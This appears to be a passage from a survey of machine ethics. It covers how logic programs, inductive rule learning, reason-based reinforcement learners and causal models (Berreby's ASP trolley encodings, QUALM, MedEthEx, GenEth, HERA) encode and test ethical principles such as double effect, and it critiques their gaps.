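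The causal rules find that turning the switch causes the collision with the one person and prevents the collision with the five. In the push case, pushing the man causes the train to hit him, and it is this collision that prevents the one with the five. All of these collisions are bad because they end somebody's life, and the program treats being alive as a right. The last stage applies the doctrine of double effect. Its central rule, in simplified form, is:

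```
impermissible(A) :- leads_to(A, E1), prevents(E1, E2), bad(E1), bad(E2).
```

An action is impermissible if it leads to a bad event that prevents another bad event. The push matches this rule, but the switch does not, because the death on the side track prevents nothing. Similar rules cover harms that bring about a good event and actions that block a good one. The proportionality rule compares the number of people in each collision and permits the switch, since one is fewer than five. These rules leave the solver with one answer set, in which the agent turns the switch. If we swap the numbers, the proportionality rule forbids the switch.

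The program does not represent intentions. Berreby and colleagues merge the second and third conditions of the doctrine, arguing that using an event as a means amounts to intending it. As a result, a bystander who turns the switch because he hates the man on the side track gets the same permission as one who regrets the death.

### Eight principles and three treatments

The 2017 framework encodes eight principles, which Berreby and colleagues apply to a case where a doctor must choose between three experimental treatments. Out of 100 patients, Alpha cures 15 and kills 20, Beta cures 30 and kills 25, and Gamma cures 50 and kills 30. With Gamma, 30 of the cured survive only because they receive organs from the 30 who die. The doctor's model of the Good contains a single value, helpfulness. Curing somebody displays it, killing somebody displays its opposite, and leaving somebody unchanged displays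 neither.

| Principle | An action is impermissible if | Treatments permitted |
|---|---|---|
| No purely harmful acts | it has bad consequences and no good ones | Alpha, Beta, Gamma |
| Least bad consequence | its worst consequence is worse than another action's worst | Alpha |
| Benefits against costs | its total weight is negative | Beta, Gamma |
| Act utilitarianism | another action has a greater total weight | Gamma |
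| Rule utilitarianism | the actions under its rule have a negative total | Alpha, Beta, Gamma |
| Code of conduct | it causes a killing | None |
| Kant's formula of the end in itself | it affects people in a way that is not its aim | None |
| Double effect | it is bad in itself, achieves a good through a bad effect, or does more harm than good | Beta |

Because the models are separate, a programmer can replace one and keep the rest. Berreby and her co-authors replace helpfulness with a right to life. Under their theory of rights, any event that affects people without violating the right counts as good, including one that leaves them as ill as before. Alpha now scores 15 + 65 − 20 = 60, Beta scores 30 + 45 − 25 = 50, and Gamma scores 50 + 20 − 30 = 40. Act utilitarianism now selects Alpha instead of Gamma, although Alpha kills more patients than it cures. The utilitarian rule is the same in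 both runs, so the change comes entirely from the programmer's definition of "good".

Some of the encodings are crude. Kant's formula forbids treating people merely as a means, but the rule that encodes it forbids any effect on people that the agent did not aim at, which prohibits nearly everything a doctor does. The rule would also permit an act whose only effect on anyone is a death, if that death is the declared aim. The authors present their rules as one of many possible translations, though.

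The causal rules printed in 2017 also cover only events that occur, not prevention, so the trolley cases need the 2015 rules. Under the 2017 rules alone, turning the switch would count as causing one death with no benefit.

### Removing the harm

Pereira and Saptawijaya developed another way of finding out whether a harm is a means. If it is, the good would not have come about without it. Saptawijaya and Pereira, in *From Logic Programming to Machine Ethics*, therefore have a program remove the harm and check whether the good still follows. Nobody has to label a killing as intentional, as in their earlier model. Their system, QUALM, combines three techniques:

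- *Abduction* is a search for assumptions that would yield a goal. If the goal is to save the five and the permitted assumptions are the agent's possible actions, abduction returns the actions that would save them.
- *Updating* changes the program's facts and rules as the agent learns more, and new information can override old.
- A *counterfactual query* asks what would have been true if some event had not happened.

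In *Counterfactuals in logic programming*, Pereira and Saptawijaya (2016) follow the computer scientist Judea Pearl's procedure for counterfactuals but leave out his probabilities. QUALM uses abduction to infer the background of what actually happened. It then makes a temporary update in which the event in question did not happen, keeps the rest of the background fixed, and checks the outcome.

One of their examples is the switch case in fog, with a heavy man sitting on the side track. The track in fact loops back towards the five, so that only the man's body would stop the trolley, but in the fog it looks like an ordinary siding. A simplified version of the program is:

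```
1. hit :- divert.
2. saved :- divert, straight.
3. saved :- hit, heavy, loop.
4. straight :- foggy.
5. loop :- not foggy.
6. heavy.
7. foggy.
```

Given the goal `saved`, abduction returns `divert`. The man's death counts as a means if the counterfactual "if the man had not been hit, the five would not have been saved" is true. To test this, QUALM keeps `divert` and makes `hit` false. Line 2 still yields `saved`, so the counterfactual is false. The man's death is therefore a side effect, and the doctrine of double effect permits the action.

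When the fog lifts, an update withdraws `foggy`. Line 5 now yields `loop`, and line 2 no longer applies. Only line 3 can now derive `saved`, and it needs `hit`. If we remove `hit`, the five die. The sentence is now true, so the death is a means and the doctrine forbids the action. The ordinary switch case gives the same result as the foggy day, and the push case the same as the clear day.

Line 4 is meant to represent what the agent believes about the track, although read literally it means that fog straightens the track. The program cannot record that the agent believes one thing while another is true. This shortcut works for an agent with a single viewpoint, but it would fail if the program had to compare the agent's belief with the facts or with somebody else's belief.

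Saptawijaya and Pereira report that most philosophers consider it permissible to divert the trolley even when the track loops. The philosopher Frances Kamm proposed the doctrine of triple effect to account for this judgment. It forbids acting *in order that* a harm occur but allows acting *because* it will occur. Saptawijaya and Pereira's *Logic Programming for Modeling Morality* contrasts the loop case with a variant in which the looping track is empty until the agent pushes a heavy man onto it. The doctrines of double and triple effect both forbid pushing him.

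Counterfactuals capture Kamm's distinction less convincingly than the one between means and side effects. In one example, the agent pushes a heavy cart onto the looping track without knowing that a man is inside. Saptawijaya and Pereira classify the man's death as a means, then excuse it under triple effect because he would have been hit even if the agent had not pushed *him*, as opposed to the cart. But their rules make the cart heavy enough to stop the trolley by itself, so the five would have been saved even if the man had not been hit. By their own test, his death is therefore a side effect and needs no excuse. The excuse is also too generous. It would apply equally to an agent who knew the man was in the cart, because the query does not include what the agent knew.

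QUALM can also update moral rules. In one story, a robot has to rescue a princess from a castle guarded by a giant spider and a human ninja. Under a utilitarian rule, the robot fights only if its survival score exceeds 0.6. Its score is 0.4 against the spider and 0.7 against the ninja, so it chooses the ninja. The princess then forbids it to kill a human, which leaves no acceptable plan, and the robot gives up. Finally, she imposes a knight's rule to save her at any cost, and the robot fights the spider and loses. Each change switches on a named rule or adds a condition, without requiring the rest of the program to be rewritten.

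### Following the causes or testing the alternatives

Berreby and colleagues reject counterfactual dependence as a definition of causation. In their example, Suzy breaks a bottle with a rock while Billy stands ready to throw his own if she does not. The bottle would have broken even without her throw, yet she broke it. Their rules identify her as the cause by following the events that actually happened.

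The same problem affects the counterfactual test of means. Suppose the trolley in the push case has an automatic brake that would have stopped it in time if it had not hit the man. The five would have been safe without the collision, so the test classifies the man's death as a side effect and permits the push. Berreby's rules still forbid it, because the collision actually stopped the trolley.

Tracing causes can also give the wrong answer. Suppose that somebody turns the switch, and surgeons later use the dead man's organs to save a stranger. The 2015 rules make any action impermissible if it causes a harm that leads to a good event, so they rule this one out even though the agent only wanted to save the five. The counterfactual test gives a better answer here because it concerns the stated goal of saving the five, which did not depend on the death. I therefore don't think either test is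 better in general. QUALM has the advantage that its query includes the agent's goal, although the programmer has to supply it.

The contrast is also less sharp than it first appears, because saying that an event prevented a collision is a claim about what would otherwise have happened. The 2015 program derives such claims from the links between preconditions and effects, so it does not need to simulate a second course of events. In *Event-Based and Scenario-Based Causality for Computational Ethics*, Berreby, Bourgne and Ganascia (2018) added explicit counterfactual tests to their traces. The 2018 program first establishes that a choice led to an outcome. It then simulates alternatives to check whether the outcome would have occurred without the choice, whether another choice could have produced it, and whether it was avoidable at all.

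They use the answers to adjust responsibility. A driver who hits a jaywalker on a motorway may be less to blame if the next car would certainly have hit the same person. A cook who lights an oven and leaves, knowing nobody else can get in to turn it off, is more to blame for any resulting fire than one who expected a colleague to take over. The program applies these tests only after it has found a causal chain, so Suzy still counts as having broken the bottle.

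### Duties as constraints

The programs so far mark actions as permissible or impermissible but do not contain the operators of deontic logic. Gupta, Rajasekharan and colleagues (2025), in *Modeling Deontic Modal Logic in ASP*, translate these operators into constraints on answer sets:

| Statement | Constraint | Answer sets removed |
|---|---|---|
| *p* is obligatory | `:- not p` | Those in which the program cannot derive *p* |
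| *p* is forbidden | `:- not -p` | Those in which it cannot derive that *p* is false |
| *p* is permissible | `:- -p` | Those in which it can derive that *p* is false |

A constraint can remove answer sets but cannot add conclusions. This suits obligations, because people do not always meet them. If a programmer wrote the duty to operate as the default rule `operate :- not -operate`, the program would conclude that a surgeon had operated because nobody had reported otherwise.

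The main test is Chisholm's puzzle, whose four sentences about the surgeon Jones are inconsistent in standard deontic logic. Lines 1 to 3 below encode his duties, and line 4 records that he does not operate:

```
1. -operate :- not operate, not -operate.
2. :- operate, not tell.
3. :- -operate, not -tell.
4. -operate.
```

Line 1 expresses the duty to operate in a form that gives way when Jones breaches it. No answer set can contain neither `operate` nor `-operate`, because both conditions of line 1 would then hold and it would yield `-operate`. But line 4 supplies `-operate` independently, so line 1 has no effect. If we let the solver assume either `tell` or `-tell`, line 3 leaves a single answer set, {-operate, -tell}, in which Jones keeps quiet and there is no contradiction.

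This solution has a drawback for an agent that must choose its own actions. If we delete line 4 and leave it open whether Jones operates, two answer sets remain, {operate, tell} and {-operate, -tell}. The duty to operate gives no reason to prefer the first, because it lapses as soon as he fails to operate. A robot surgeon could skip the operation and still satisfy every constraint, as long as it said nothing to the patient. Gupta and his co-authors mention an alternative by Hatschka, Ciabattoni and Eiter (2023), which uses soft constraints to give some answer sets priority over others. Such constraints could rank operating above not operating.

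The treatment of permission is also doubtful. Permission to leave a room should not stop anybody from staying, but `:- -leave` removes every answer set in which the agent definitely stays. Encoding permission to stay in the same way also removes every answer set in which the agent leaves.

Named exceptions work better. In a longer example, Jones has borrowed Smith's car and ought to return it by noon with about the same battery charge. Each duty has its own exception, which the program can derive only from listed reasons. Suppose Jones falls ill at eight and returns the car at two, with the battery at 195, down from 200. The resulting answer set contains `fail_to_return_by_noon`, and the solver, s(CASP), also prints a justification tree that traces this exception to his illness. An ordinary answer set only lists conclusions, so the tree restores some of the appeal of a proof. But if Jones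 is late without an excuse, the program has no answer set and so gives no guidance about what he should do next.

Conflicting duties can produce alternatives instead of a contradiction. Jean-Paul Sartre described a student who felt obliged both to join the French resistance and to stay with his mother. Gupta and his co-authors let each duty cancel the other and obtain one answer set in which the student joins and another in which he stays. Ganascia also addressed conflicts between ethical rules in 2015.

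### Computing answers and writing the rules

Solvers handle programs of this size easily. They first replace the variables with particular people, objects and times. Deciding whether the resulting program has an answer set is NP-complete if no rule has "or" in its conclusion, so in the worst case it is much easier than reasoning in the multi-agent STIT logic of the previous section. The trolley program is simpler still, and Berreby and colleagues note that other logic programming tools could run most of it.

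A program needs more computation when it explores alternatives. For some of its tests, the 2018 model simulates every possible combination of choices, so ten independent yes-or-no choices produce 1,024 scenarios. QUALM avoids some repeated work by storing answers for reuse, a technique called tabling. Saptawijaya and Pereira compare tabling to quick, intuitive moral judgment, as opposed to deliberation.

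People still have to write most of the ethical content. Ganascia's Aristotelian program needs a ranking of consequences. The 2017 framework needs values or rights, numerical weights for them and for the people affected, and the aim of each action. In QUALM, the programmer specifies the goal and decides which harm to test. Gupta's car example needs a list of acceptable excuses. Berreby and her co-authors wanted to shift moral reasoning from the programmer to the program, and they largely succeeded with the reasoning about causes. If somebody moves the five people to another section of track, the solver works out the new collisions and the new verdict without any new ethical rules, but it cannot work out how much a life should weigh against a right to property.

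Dyoub, Costantini and Lisi (2020), in *Logic Programming and Machine Ethics*, recommend logic programs for ethics partly because people can easily understand the rules. That is fair for short programs, but two published listings contain slips that would change the verdict. In Ganascia's Kantian program, a stray `not` makes a society ideal if there is somebody whom one *cannot* trust, so the agent would have to lie. In the 2017 framework, Berreby and colleagues call the test that weighs benefits against costs `benCosts` in one place and `benefitsCosts` in another. As printed, the doctrine of double effect therefore loses its proportionality condition and permits Alpha. The published results match the intended rules, so the errors are probably only in the printed versions. But they are easy to miss because a solver treats a condition it cannot derive as false and continues running. Dyoub and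 colleagues suggest having a program learn ethical rules from examples, in a form that people can inspect and correct.

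## Learning ethical rules from cases and translating them from text

People who cannot state a moral rule can often still say what should happen in a particular case. Inductive logic programming (ILP) is a way of finding rules from such verdicts. The system receives background facts B, positive examples E⁺ and negative examples E⁻, and looks for a set of rules H. *A Foundation Model for Zero-Shot Logical Rule Induction* (2026) gives the two conditions that H must meet, where ⊨ means "logically implies":

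```
B ∧ H ⊨ E⁺     the rules yield the positive examples
B ∧ H ⊭ E⁻     the rules do not yield the negative ones
```

A list of the positive examples would meet both conditions, so ILP systems favour simple or general rules, which also apply to new cases. Suppose trainers agree that a care robot should wake one patient for insulin and another for a heart drug, but let a third sleep through a vitamin pill. If the background facts include which missed doses do harm, the system can learn "wake the patient if missing the dose would do harm" and apply it to drugs the trainers never mentioned. Some ILP algorithms also learn rules with exceptions, like those in ASP. *Building Trustworthy AI by Addressing its 16+2 Desiderata with Goal-Directed Commonsense Reasoning* (2025) describes one such family, FOLD, which learns from small datasets.

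### A medical adviser trained on four cases

Ross held that we have several prima facie duties, but left it to intuition to decide which one takes priority when they conflict. Anderson, Anderson and Armen (2006), in *An Approach to Computing Ethics*, used ILP to learn a rule for deciding this. Their program, MedEthEx, advises on a single dilemma, in which a competent adult has refused a recommended treatment and a health worker can either accept the refusal or try again to change the patient's mind.

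Each action gets a score for each of three duties, which are to avoid harm, do good and respect autonomy. Scores run from −2 for a serious violation to +2 for the greatest satisfaction. In one case, a patient with long-standing religious objections refuses an antibiotic that would almost certainly save his life. Trying again to change his mind scores (+2, +2, −1) and accepting his refusal scores (−2, −2, +2). The right action is to accept, because his decision is fully autonomous. Subtracting the scores of the wrong action from those of the right one gives (−4, −4, +3).

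The training set contained four cases:

| Treatment | Reason for refusing | Right action | Harm avoided | Good done | Autonomy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Life-saving antibiotic | Religious belief | Accept | −4 | −4 | +3 |
| Drug that eases symptoms of a virus | False rumours about safety | Accept | 0 | −2 | +2 |
| Chemotherapy that adds a few months | Denial of having cancer | Try again | +2 | +2 | −2 |
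| Removal of a disfiguring growth | Resignation, probably from depression | Try again | 0 | +4 | −2 |

Swapping the two actions in each case produced four negative examples. From these eight examples, MedEthEx learned that one action is preferable to another if the differences between their scores satisfy at least one of these lines:

```
1. autonomy ≥ 3
2. harm_avoided ≥ -1, good_done ≥ -3, autonomy ≥ -1
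3. harm_avoided ≥ 1, autonomy ≥ -2
4. good_done ≥ 3, autonomy ≥ -2
```

(The published rule also contains conditions of the form "≥ −4", which always hold.) In words, a health worker should challenge a patient's refusal if it is not fully autonomous and accepting it would either allow some harm or deprive the patient of a large benefit.

The dilemma has 18 possible cases, and the learned rule gives one verdict in each. If the refusal is fully autonomous, the worker should accept it in all nine cases. The other nine come out as follows, with asterisks on the training cases:

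| Refusal not fully autonomous | No benefit at stake | Some benefit | Large benefit |
|---|---|---|---|
| No harm at stake | Accept | Accept* | Try again* |
| Some harm | Try again | Try again* | Try again |
| Severe harm | Try again | Try again | Try again |

Some of these verdicts are better supported than others. If the worker should accept a fully autonomous refusal even when it leads to death, the worker should surely accept one with less at stake. But no training case settles what to do when there is some harm at stake and no benefit. MedEthEx extends line 3 to that case only because no negative example rules it out. Anderson and colleagues call such extensions "somewhat speculative" and expect further cases to correct them where necessary.

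### GenEth and its test

MedEthEx began with three duties and a fixed scale, but its successor, *GenEth* (Anderson and Anderson, 2014), begins without either. An ethicist describes a case, names the features that matter and picks the right action, and GenEth infers whether there is a duty to increase or reduce each feature. If two cases have identical scores but opposite verdicts, the program flags a contradiction. The ethicist must then change a verdict, name a feature they had overlooked, or use a finer scale.

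One of GenEth's domains is assisted driving, where a car has to decide whether to take control from its driver. A case about a driver speeding to hospital added two features, keeping to the speed limit and preventing imminent harm to people. After six cases, GenEth had learned a principle with five alternative clauses. One clause makes an action preferable if it does better at staying in lane, and another does the same for preventing imminent harm.

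These two clauses can conflict. If the car can avoid a pedestrian only by leaving its lane, staying in lane and swerving are each preferable to the other. GenEth treats mutual preference as a tie, so the principle as printed ranks running over the pedestrian as equal to swerving. Anderson and Anderson acknowledge that six cases cannot cover everything such a car would face. Adding this case would force a correction, but someone has to think of it before the car encounters it.

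In an evaluation of GenEth, five ethicists answered 28 multiple-choice questions from four domains. Their answers matched the program's 123 times out of 140 (88%), and a majority agreed with it on every question. However, 60% of the questions were training cases, and one of the ethicists worked on the project and agreed with the program every time. Without that person, the figure is 95 out of 112 (85%). The most contested domain was treatment refusal, the dilemma MedEthEx was built for.

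### Whose intuitions?

Hooker and Kim object to any use of ethicists' intuitions as training data. Morally irrelevant details can sway people's intuitions, and Hooker and Kim argue that professional ethicists do no better than anyone else. Their evidence about ethicists is indirect, since the review they cite compares ethicists' beliefs with their behaviour, as they admit in a footnote. They also point out that the method has nothing to learn from when ethicists disagree.

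Anderson and Anderson hold that machines should not make decisions in such cases. Hooker and Kim answer that a machine may have no way to abstain, because doing nothing is also a choice. The Andersons' position works well for an adviser like MedEthEx, which can hand a hard question back to its user, but less well for a self-driving car with a pedestrian in front of it.

Another of their criticisms seems mistaken to me. They imagine a company that could please ten thousand shareholders by giving false testimony and sending an innocent manager to prison. To protect her, they argue, the program would have to score the violation of her autonomy at −10,001. That would be true if the program added up the scores, but Anderson and colleagues rejected simple weighted sums as too crude. If false testimony scores −2 for autonomy and honest testimony scores +2, the difference is 4, so line 1 of the MedEthEx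 rule favours honesty however large the benefit, and no other line favours the false testimony.

Hooker and Kim are more convincing about where the scores come from. A learner that takes the scores as given cannot detect a wrong one. In one of the Andersons' examples, a patient declines a medicine that would make her slightly more comfortable, and a system must decide whether to notify an overseer. The Andersons score notifying the overseer as a violation of her autonomy. Hooker and Kim disagree, because it does not interfere with anything she plans to do, even if she would prefer the overseer not to know.

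Their own method permits notification even if the patient would lose privileges as a result, provided she gave informed consent beforehand. But people still have to identify the reasons behind each action and judge what it is rational to believe about its effects, and the disagreements could easily recur in those judgments.

### A chatbot that revises its rules

Companies' codes of conduct ask for things like honesty and empathy, which are too abstract to settle most conversations with customers. Dyoub, Costantini and Lisi (2019), in *Towards Ethical Machines Via Logic Programming*, argue that experts cannot write detailed rules for every situation in advance. They combine ASP, for reasoning with the rules, with an ILP tool called ILED, which revises the rules as new cases arrive. A trainer enters a customer's question, the chatbot's answer and a verdict on the answer. The first four cases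 in their example are:

| The chatbot's answer | Verdict | An answer is now unethical if |
|---|---|---|
| Calls a product a healthy way to lose weight, without evidence | Unethical | it is an answer |
| Makes a claim with evidence | Acceptable | it lacks evidence |
| Exploits emotions and spreads a false belief | Unethical | it lacks evidence |
| Exploits emotions without spreading a false belief | Acceptable | it lacks evidence or spreads a false belief |

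After one case, every answer counts as unethical, and the second case corrects this. The fourth verdict is odd, because Dyoub and colleagues write in the same paper that evoking fear or sadness to manipulate customers is wrong. ILED cannot detect this tension and fits the verdict it receives. The experiment used few examples, and Dyoub and colleagues left testing in real conversations for later. A working chatbot would also need a way to determine whether an answer lacks evidence.

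### Steering a learner with reasons

Researchers have also used learned rules to guide reinforcement learners. *Acting for the Right Reasons* (2024) proposed giving such an agent a revisable theory of reasons, based on work by Horty. The theory consists of default rules and a ranking among them. Dargasz (2025), in *Integrating Reason-Based Moral Decision-Making in the Reinforcement Learning Architecture*, built and tested a version in a simulated world where an agent delivers packages across a narrow bridge. The agent can learn two moral rules:

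- If somebody is on the bridge, do not push them off.
- If somebody is in the water, rescue them.

When the agent has a duty to rescue someone, a neural network trained for rescues takes over. The duty not to push filters out actions that are likely to knock anyone off, while the agent carries on with its delivery. If the two duties conflict and the agent has no ranking for them, it picks one at random.

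When the agent violates a duty, a "moral judge" tells it which duty it violated and which fact gave rise to that duty. Suppose the agent stays off the bridge to avoid a collision while someone is drowning. The judge replies that the agent should have attempted a rescue because someone was in the water. The agent then adds the rescue rule, if it doesn't already have it, and ranks it above the rule it had followed.

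After training, the agent delivered its package in all 1,000 test runs and carried out a rescue in all 631 runs in which somebody fell in. In 44 runs, the duty to rescue conflicted with the duty not to push anyone off the bridge, and the agent pushed somebody each time, following the ranking it had learned. Dargasz compared it with an agent trained on a single reward that combined deliveries, rescues and pushes. The second agent also made every delivery, carried out a rescue in all 874 runs that called for one, and pushed nobody. It had learned that it could wait one step for the bridge to clear and still reach the drowning person in time.

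The reason-based agent could not find this solution because it ranks duties without estimating consequences. Dargasz sees an advantage in ignoring such details, since they may differ in another environment. The rival, for example, had also learned where the person would fall in and went there to wait.

The judge in these tests was a program that already contained both rules and their ranking. The tests therefore showed that the agent could copy a consistent theory, which is easier than learning from people who disagree or change their minds. The judge was programmed to expect the agent to rescue whoever had fallen in first. Even after the agent had learned the right theory, its rescue network went to the nearest person instead, because the network's reward depended only on getting everybody out quickly.

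*Breaking Up with Normatively Monolithic Agency with GRACE* (Jahn, Muskalla and colleagues, 2026) extends the design to other kinds of agents. Its main example is a language-model therapy assistant. Jahn and colleagues argue that a fixed set of rules would have to capture the moral complexity of its setting in advance, which is hardly realistic for general-purpose systems. In GRACE, an adviser can add reasons case by case. They illustrate the architecture with scenarios and leave a fuller empirical evaluation to future work.

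### Translation by language models

When rules already exist as text, a language model can translate them into logic. Much of the recent work concerns law, because experts can compare the translation with an official text. *Structured Four-Stage Legal Translation* (2026) reports on translating traffic rules into Prolog, a logic programming language. Direct translation got 60% of the rules right, and translation through Logical English, a restricted form of English, got 55%. The best prompt had the model identify who does what and fill in unstated parts of the scene before writing the rule. It got 75% right, which is still far too low for a driverless car.

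Errors that stop a program from running are the easiest to catch, but others change its meaning. In *Can Legislation Be Made Machine-Readable in PROLEG?* (2026), legal experts check machine-written versions of European data protection rules for mismatched predicates, logical gaps and distortions of the law. For example, if one rule concludes `consented` and another tests for `gave_consent`, the second rule never applies. People also write mismatched names, such as `benCosts` and `benefitsCosts` in the framework of Berreby and her co-authors.

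*Toward Robust Legal Text Formalization into Defeasible Deontic Logic using LLMs* (2025) adds a check that each rule has the right deontic operator, since a model can turn a permission into an obligation. The study also found that output varied between runs even with fixed settings, so an expert's approval of one translation does not apply to the next.

Testing only the final answers can miss errors, because a program may reach the right answer through a wrong rule. In *DeonticBench* (2026), which tests reasoning over statutes, a generated program passes if it runs without errors and its answer matches the correct one. For the reference programs, human annotators also check that the rules cover every legally relevant condition and that the case facts do not reveal the answer.

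Moral texts are harder to check. *Consistency Is Not Validity* (2026) uses a language model to extract dilemmas from texts and write the competing duties as constraints for a solver. Because the model is prompted to make the duties mutually exclusive when possible, a conflict the solver finds may come from the prompt instead of the story. For example, someone torn between keeping an appointment and helping a neighbour might have been able to phone ahead.

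### Writing the rules and choosing them

A common complaint about logic-based ethics, which also applies to cognitive calculi, is that people have to write all the knowledge by hand. Part of this work is writing formulas. AI systems now write formal mathematics at scale, with computers checking the proofs, so there is little reason to expect writing formulas to remain a serious obstacle in ethics.

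The other part is deciding which ethical statements are right. A proof checker can find an invalid step in an argument about the pedestrian, but it cannot establish that a life matters more than staying in lane unless somebody supplies that premise. When a system learns from cases, people must still make ethical judgments, but they supply verdicts and scores instead of rules, which they may find easier. Translating text with a language model could add to the work, because the model can produce rules much faster than ethicists can review them.

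## Judging actions and plans with causal models

Applying an ethical rule requires knowing what each action would cause, whether people wrote the rule or a program learned it. The logic programs for the trolley cases derived these effects from rules about events. Another method is to write the causal facts as equations, one for each consequence, and check several ethical principles against the same equations. *The HERA Approach To Morally Competent Robots* (Lindner, Bentzen and Nebel, 2017) presents a software library that does this. HERA stands for "hybrid ethical reasoning agents".

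They give three reasons for including several principles. An action that satisfies more than one may be acceptable to more people. If the principles conflict, the robot can express doubt and ask somebody. Designers can also give different robots different moral outlooks.

### The causal agency model

HERA describes a situation by a *causal agency model*, which contains:

- the available actions, of which the agent performs exactly one (refraining counts as an action);
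- the possible consequences, each either true or false;
- an equation for each consequence, with no circular dependencies;
- a list of what the agent intends in performing each action;
- a utility, which is a whole number, for each action and consequence.

The 2017 paper does not include the push case, but it is easy to write in this format:

```
man_dies   := push
five_saved := man_dies

intended in pushing:  push, five_saved

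utilities:  man_dies   -1     not man_dies   +1
            five_saved +5     not five_saved -5
            push        0     refrain         0
```

If the agent pushes, the man dies, and his death in front of the trolley saves the five. If the agent refrains, neither consequence occurs.

The utilitarian formula permits an option if no alternative has a higher total utility. Pushing scores −1 + 5 = 4 and refraining scores 1 − 5 = −4, so only pushing is permitted.

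The Pareto principle permits any option that no other option dominates. One option dominates another if it keeps all of the other's good consequences, adds no bad ones, and is better in at least one respect. Pushing the man kills him but saves the five, so neither pushing nor refraining dominates the other, and the principle permits both.

The doctrine of double effect also needs a definition of causation. HERA counts *c* as a *but-for cause* of *d* if both are true and *d* would have been false without *c*. To test this, the program makes *c* false, ignores the equation for *c*, and recalculates whatever depends on it. In the table, *c* ⇝ *d* means that *c* is a but-for cause of *d*, and I*c* means that the agent intends *c*:

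| Condition | Formula | Pushing |
|---|---|---|
| The act is not bad in itself | u(act) ≥ 0 | Passes (0) |
| The agent intends nothing bad | I*c* → u(*c*) ≥ 0, for every *c* | Passes |
| The agent intends something good | I*c* ∧ u(*c*) > 0, for some *c* | Passes (`five_saved`) |
| Nothing bad is a means to something good | ¬(*c* ⇝ *d* ∧ u(*c*) < 0 ∧ u(*d*) > 0), for all *c* and *d* | Fails |
| The effects of the act are good on balance | u(all its effects) > 0 | Passes (4) |

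Pushing fails the condition on means because, if the program makes `man_dies` false, `five_saved` becomes false too. The doctrine therefore forbids it.

Because the model lists intentions separately, HERA can distinguish two bystanders whom the 2015 trolley program of Berreby and her co-authors treats alike. If a bystander turns the switch in order to kill the man on the side track, the model lists his death as an intended consequence, and the act fails the condition against bad intentions.

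### Four dilemmas

Lindner and his co-authors tried the principles on three dilemmas. One is the switch case. In another, a boat will sink with everyone aboard unless the crew throws the biggest person into the sea, which would save the other three. In the last, a care robot wants an elderly man to exercise and falsely tells him that it will go to the junkyard if he does not. The table adds the push case:

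| Action | Utilitarian | Pareto | Double effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Turn the switch | Permitted | Permitted | Permitted |
| Throw the biggest person overboard | Permitted | Permitted | Permitted |
| Lie to the elderly man | Permitted | Permitted | Forbidden |
| Push the bystander | Permitted | Permitted | Forbidden |

Like the push, the lie uses something bad as a means to something good. It gives the man a false belief that motivates him to exercise, which makes him healthy. The Pareto principle forbids refraining only in the boat case, where the biggest person dies either way.

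The boat verdict is hard to reconcile with the push verdict. Lindner and colleagues defend it by pointing out that the biggest person would have drowned anyway, so throwing them overboard is not a but-for cause of their death. But the condition on means is about what the death brings about. The act passes that condition because, in their equations, the boat stays afloat if the crew throws the person out, whether or not the person dies. One could write the push case in the same way:

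```
man_dies   := push
five_saved := push
```

If the program now makes `man_dies` false, the five are still safe, so the doctrine permits the push. This version is arguably more accurate, since the man's weight, rather than his death, stops the trolley. This is the problem of closeness again, and here the verdict depends on how the modeler wrote one equation.

The HERA team built a robot, IMMANUEL, that states its verdict on a dilemma and names the condition an action violates. The team acknowledges that causal agency models do not represent people explicitly, so a principle cannot take into account whether someone who is harmed also benefits. In a 2018 extension, which Lindner summarises in *Felix Lindner Publications*, he and Bentzen added the people affected and the agent's goals so that they could formalise Kant's rule against treating anyone merely as a means. They offer several readings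 of the rule and report that they still cannot handle one of Kant's own cases.

### From single actions to plans

Robots usually need several actions to reach a goal, and judging each one separately can give the wrong answer. Waking a patient makes things slightly worse, so a utilitarian check of that step alone would forbid it, even if the next step is to give her a drug she needs. *Moral Permissibility of Action Plans* (Lindner, Mattmüller and Nebel, 2019) therefore applies ethical principles to whole plans.

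They begin with an ordinary planning task, which consists of variables, actions, a starting state and a goal. Each action has preconditions, which must hold before the agent can perform it, and effects, which change the values of variables. A plan is a sequence of actions that leads from the start to the goal. Lindner and his co-authors add events that happen automatically at fixed times, and a utility for every action and every fact. Their version of the push case is, in words:

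```
variables:  man is onBridge or deadOnTrack
            men are alive or dead
start:      man onBridge, men alive
goal:       men alive
push:       requires man onBridge; makes man deadOnTrack
trolley:    at time 1, if man is onBridge, makes men dead

utilities:  push -1
            man onBridge +1, man deadOnTrack -1
            men alive +5, men dead -5
```

The value of a plan is the sum of the utilities of the facts in its final state. Six principles can then judge it:

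| Principle | A plan is permissible if | Switch | Push |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deontology | none of its actions is bad in itself | Yes | No |
| Utilitarianism | no reachable state has a higher value | Yes | Yes |
| Do no harm | skipping some of its actions would not remove any harm from the final state | No | No |
| Asimov's law | no other plan would avoid any harm in the final state | No | No |
| No instrumental harm | no harm in the final state is a means to the goal | Yes | No |
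| Double effect | it passes deontology and no instrumental harm, its goal includes something good and nothing bad, and its final state has positive value | Yes | No |

Asimov's law also forbids doing nothing in both cases, because the agent could have saved the five. The law therefore leaves the agent with no permissible plan.

Only the final state counts, so a robot could burn somebody, treat the burn until it healed, and pass the do-no-harm test. A designer can prevent this by adding a fact such as "somebody was burned", which becomes true when the injury happens and stays true.

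### When is a harm in a plan a means?

Like Pereira and Saptawijaya's QUALM, the program tests whether a harm is a means by removing it, here from the effects of the plan's actions. In the push case, deleting `deadOnTrack` leaves the man on the bridge, and the trolley kills the five. The value `deadOnTrack` combines the man's position with his death. If the model had separate variables for the two, a program could delete his death but leave his body in the trolley's path, and the harm would no longer count as a means.

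Longer plans raise another difficulty, because several actions can have the same effect. Lindner and his co-authors give two examples. In the first, an agent switches on a lamp and lights a candle to see an object. Each illuminates the room, so deleting that effect from only one of them makes no difference. The program has to delete it from both to show that the light was a means. But deleting every occurrence does not always work. In the second example, an agent presses a toggle switch twice. Removing both presses does not change the lamp's final state, but removing one does.

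The program must therefore try every combination of occurrences. They criticise an earlier sketch by Govindarajulu and Bringsjord for overlooking such combinations.

This makes the test take a lot of computation. If 20 actions in a plan have the same harmful effect, there are more than a million combinations to check. A program can check any one of them quickly, and a single combination can be enough to prove that the plan uses harm as a means. But to prove that the plan is permissible, the program may have to rule out all of them. Lindner and colleagues prove that the problem is co-NP-complete, so no known method is fast in every case. The same result holds for double effect and for the do-no-harm principle, where the program has to check what happens when each combination of actions is skipped.

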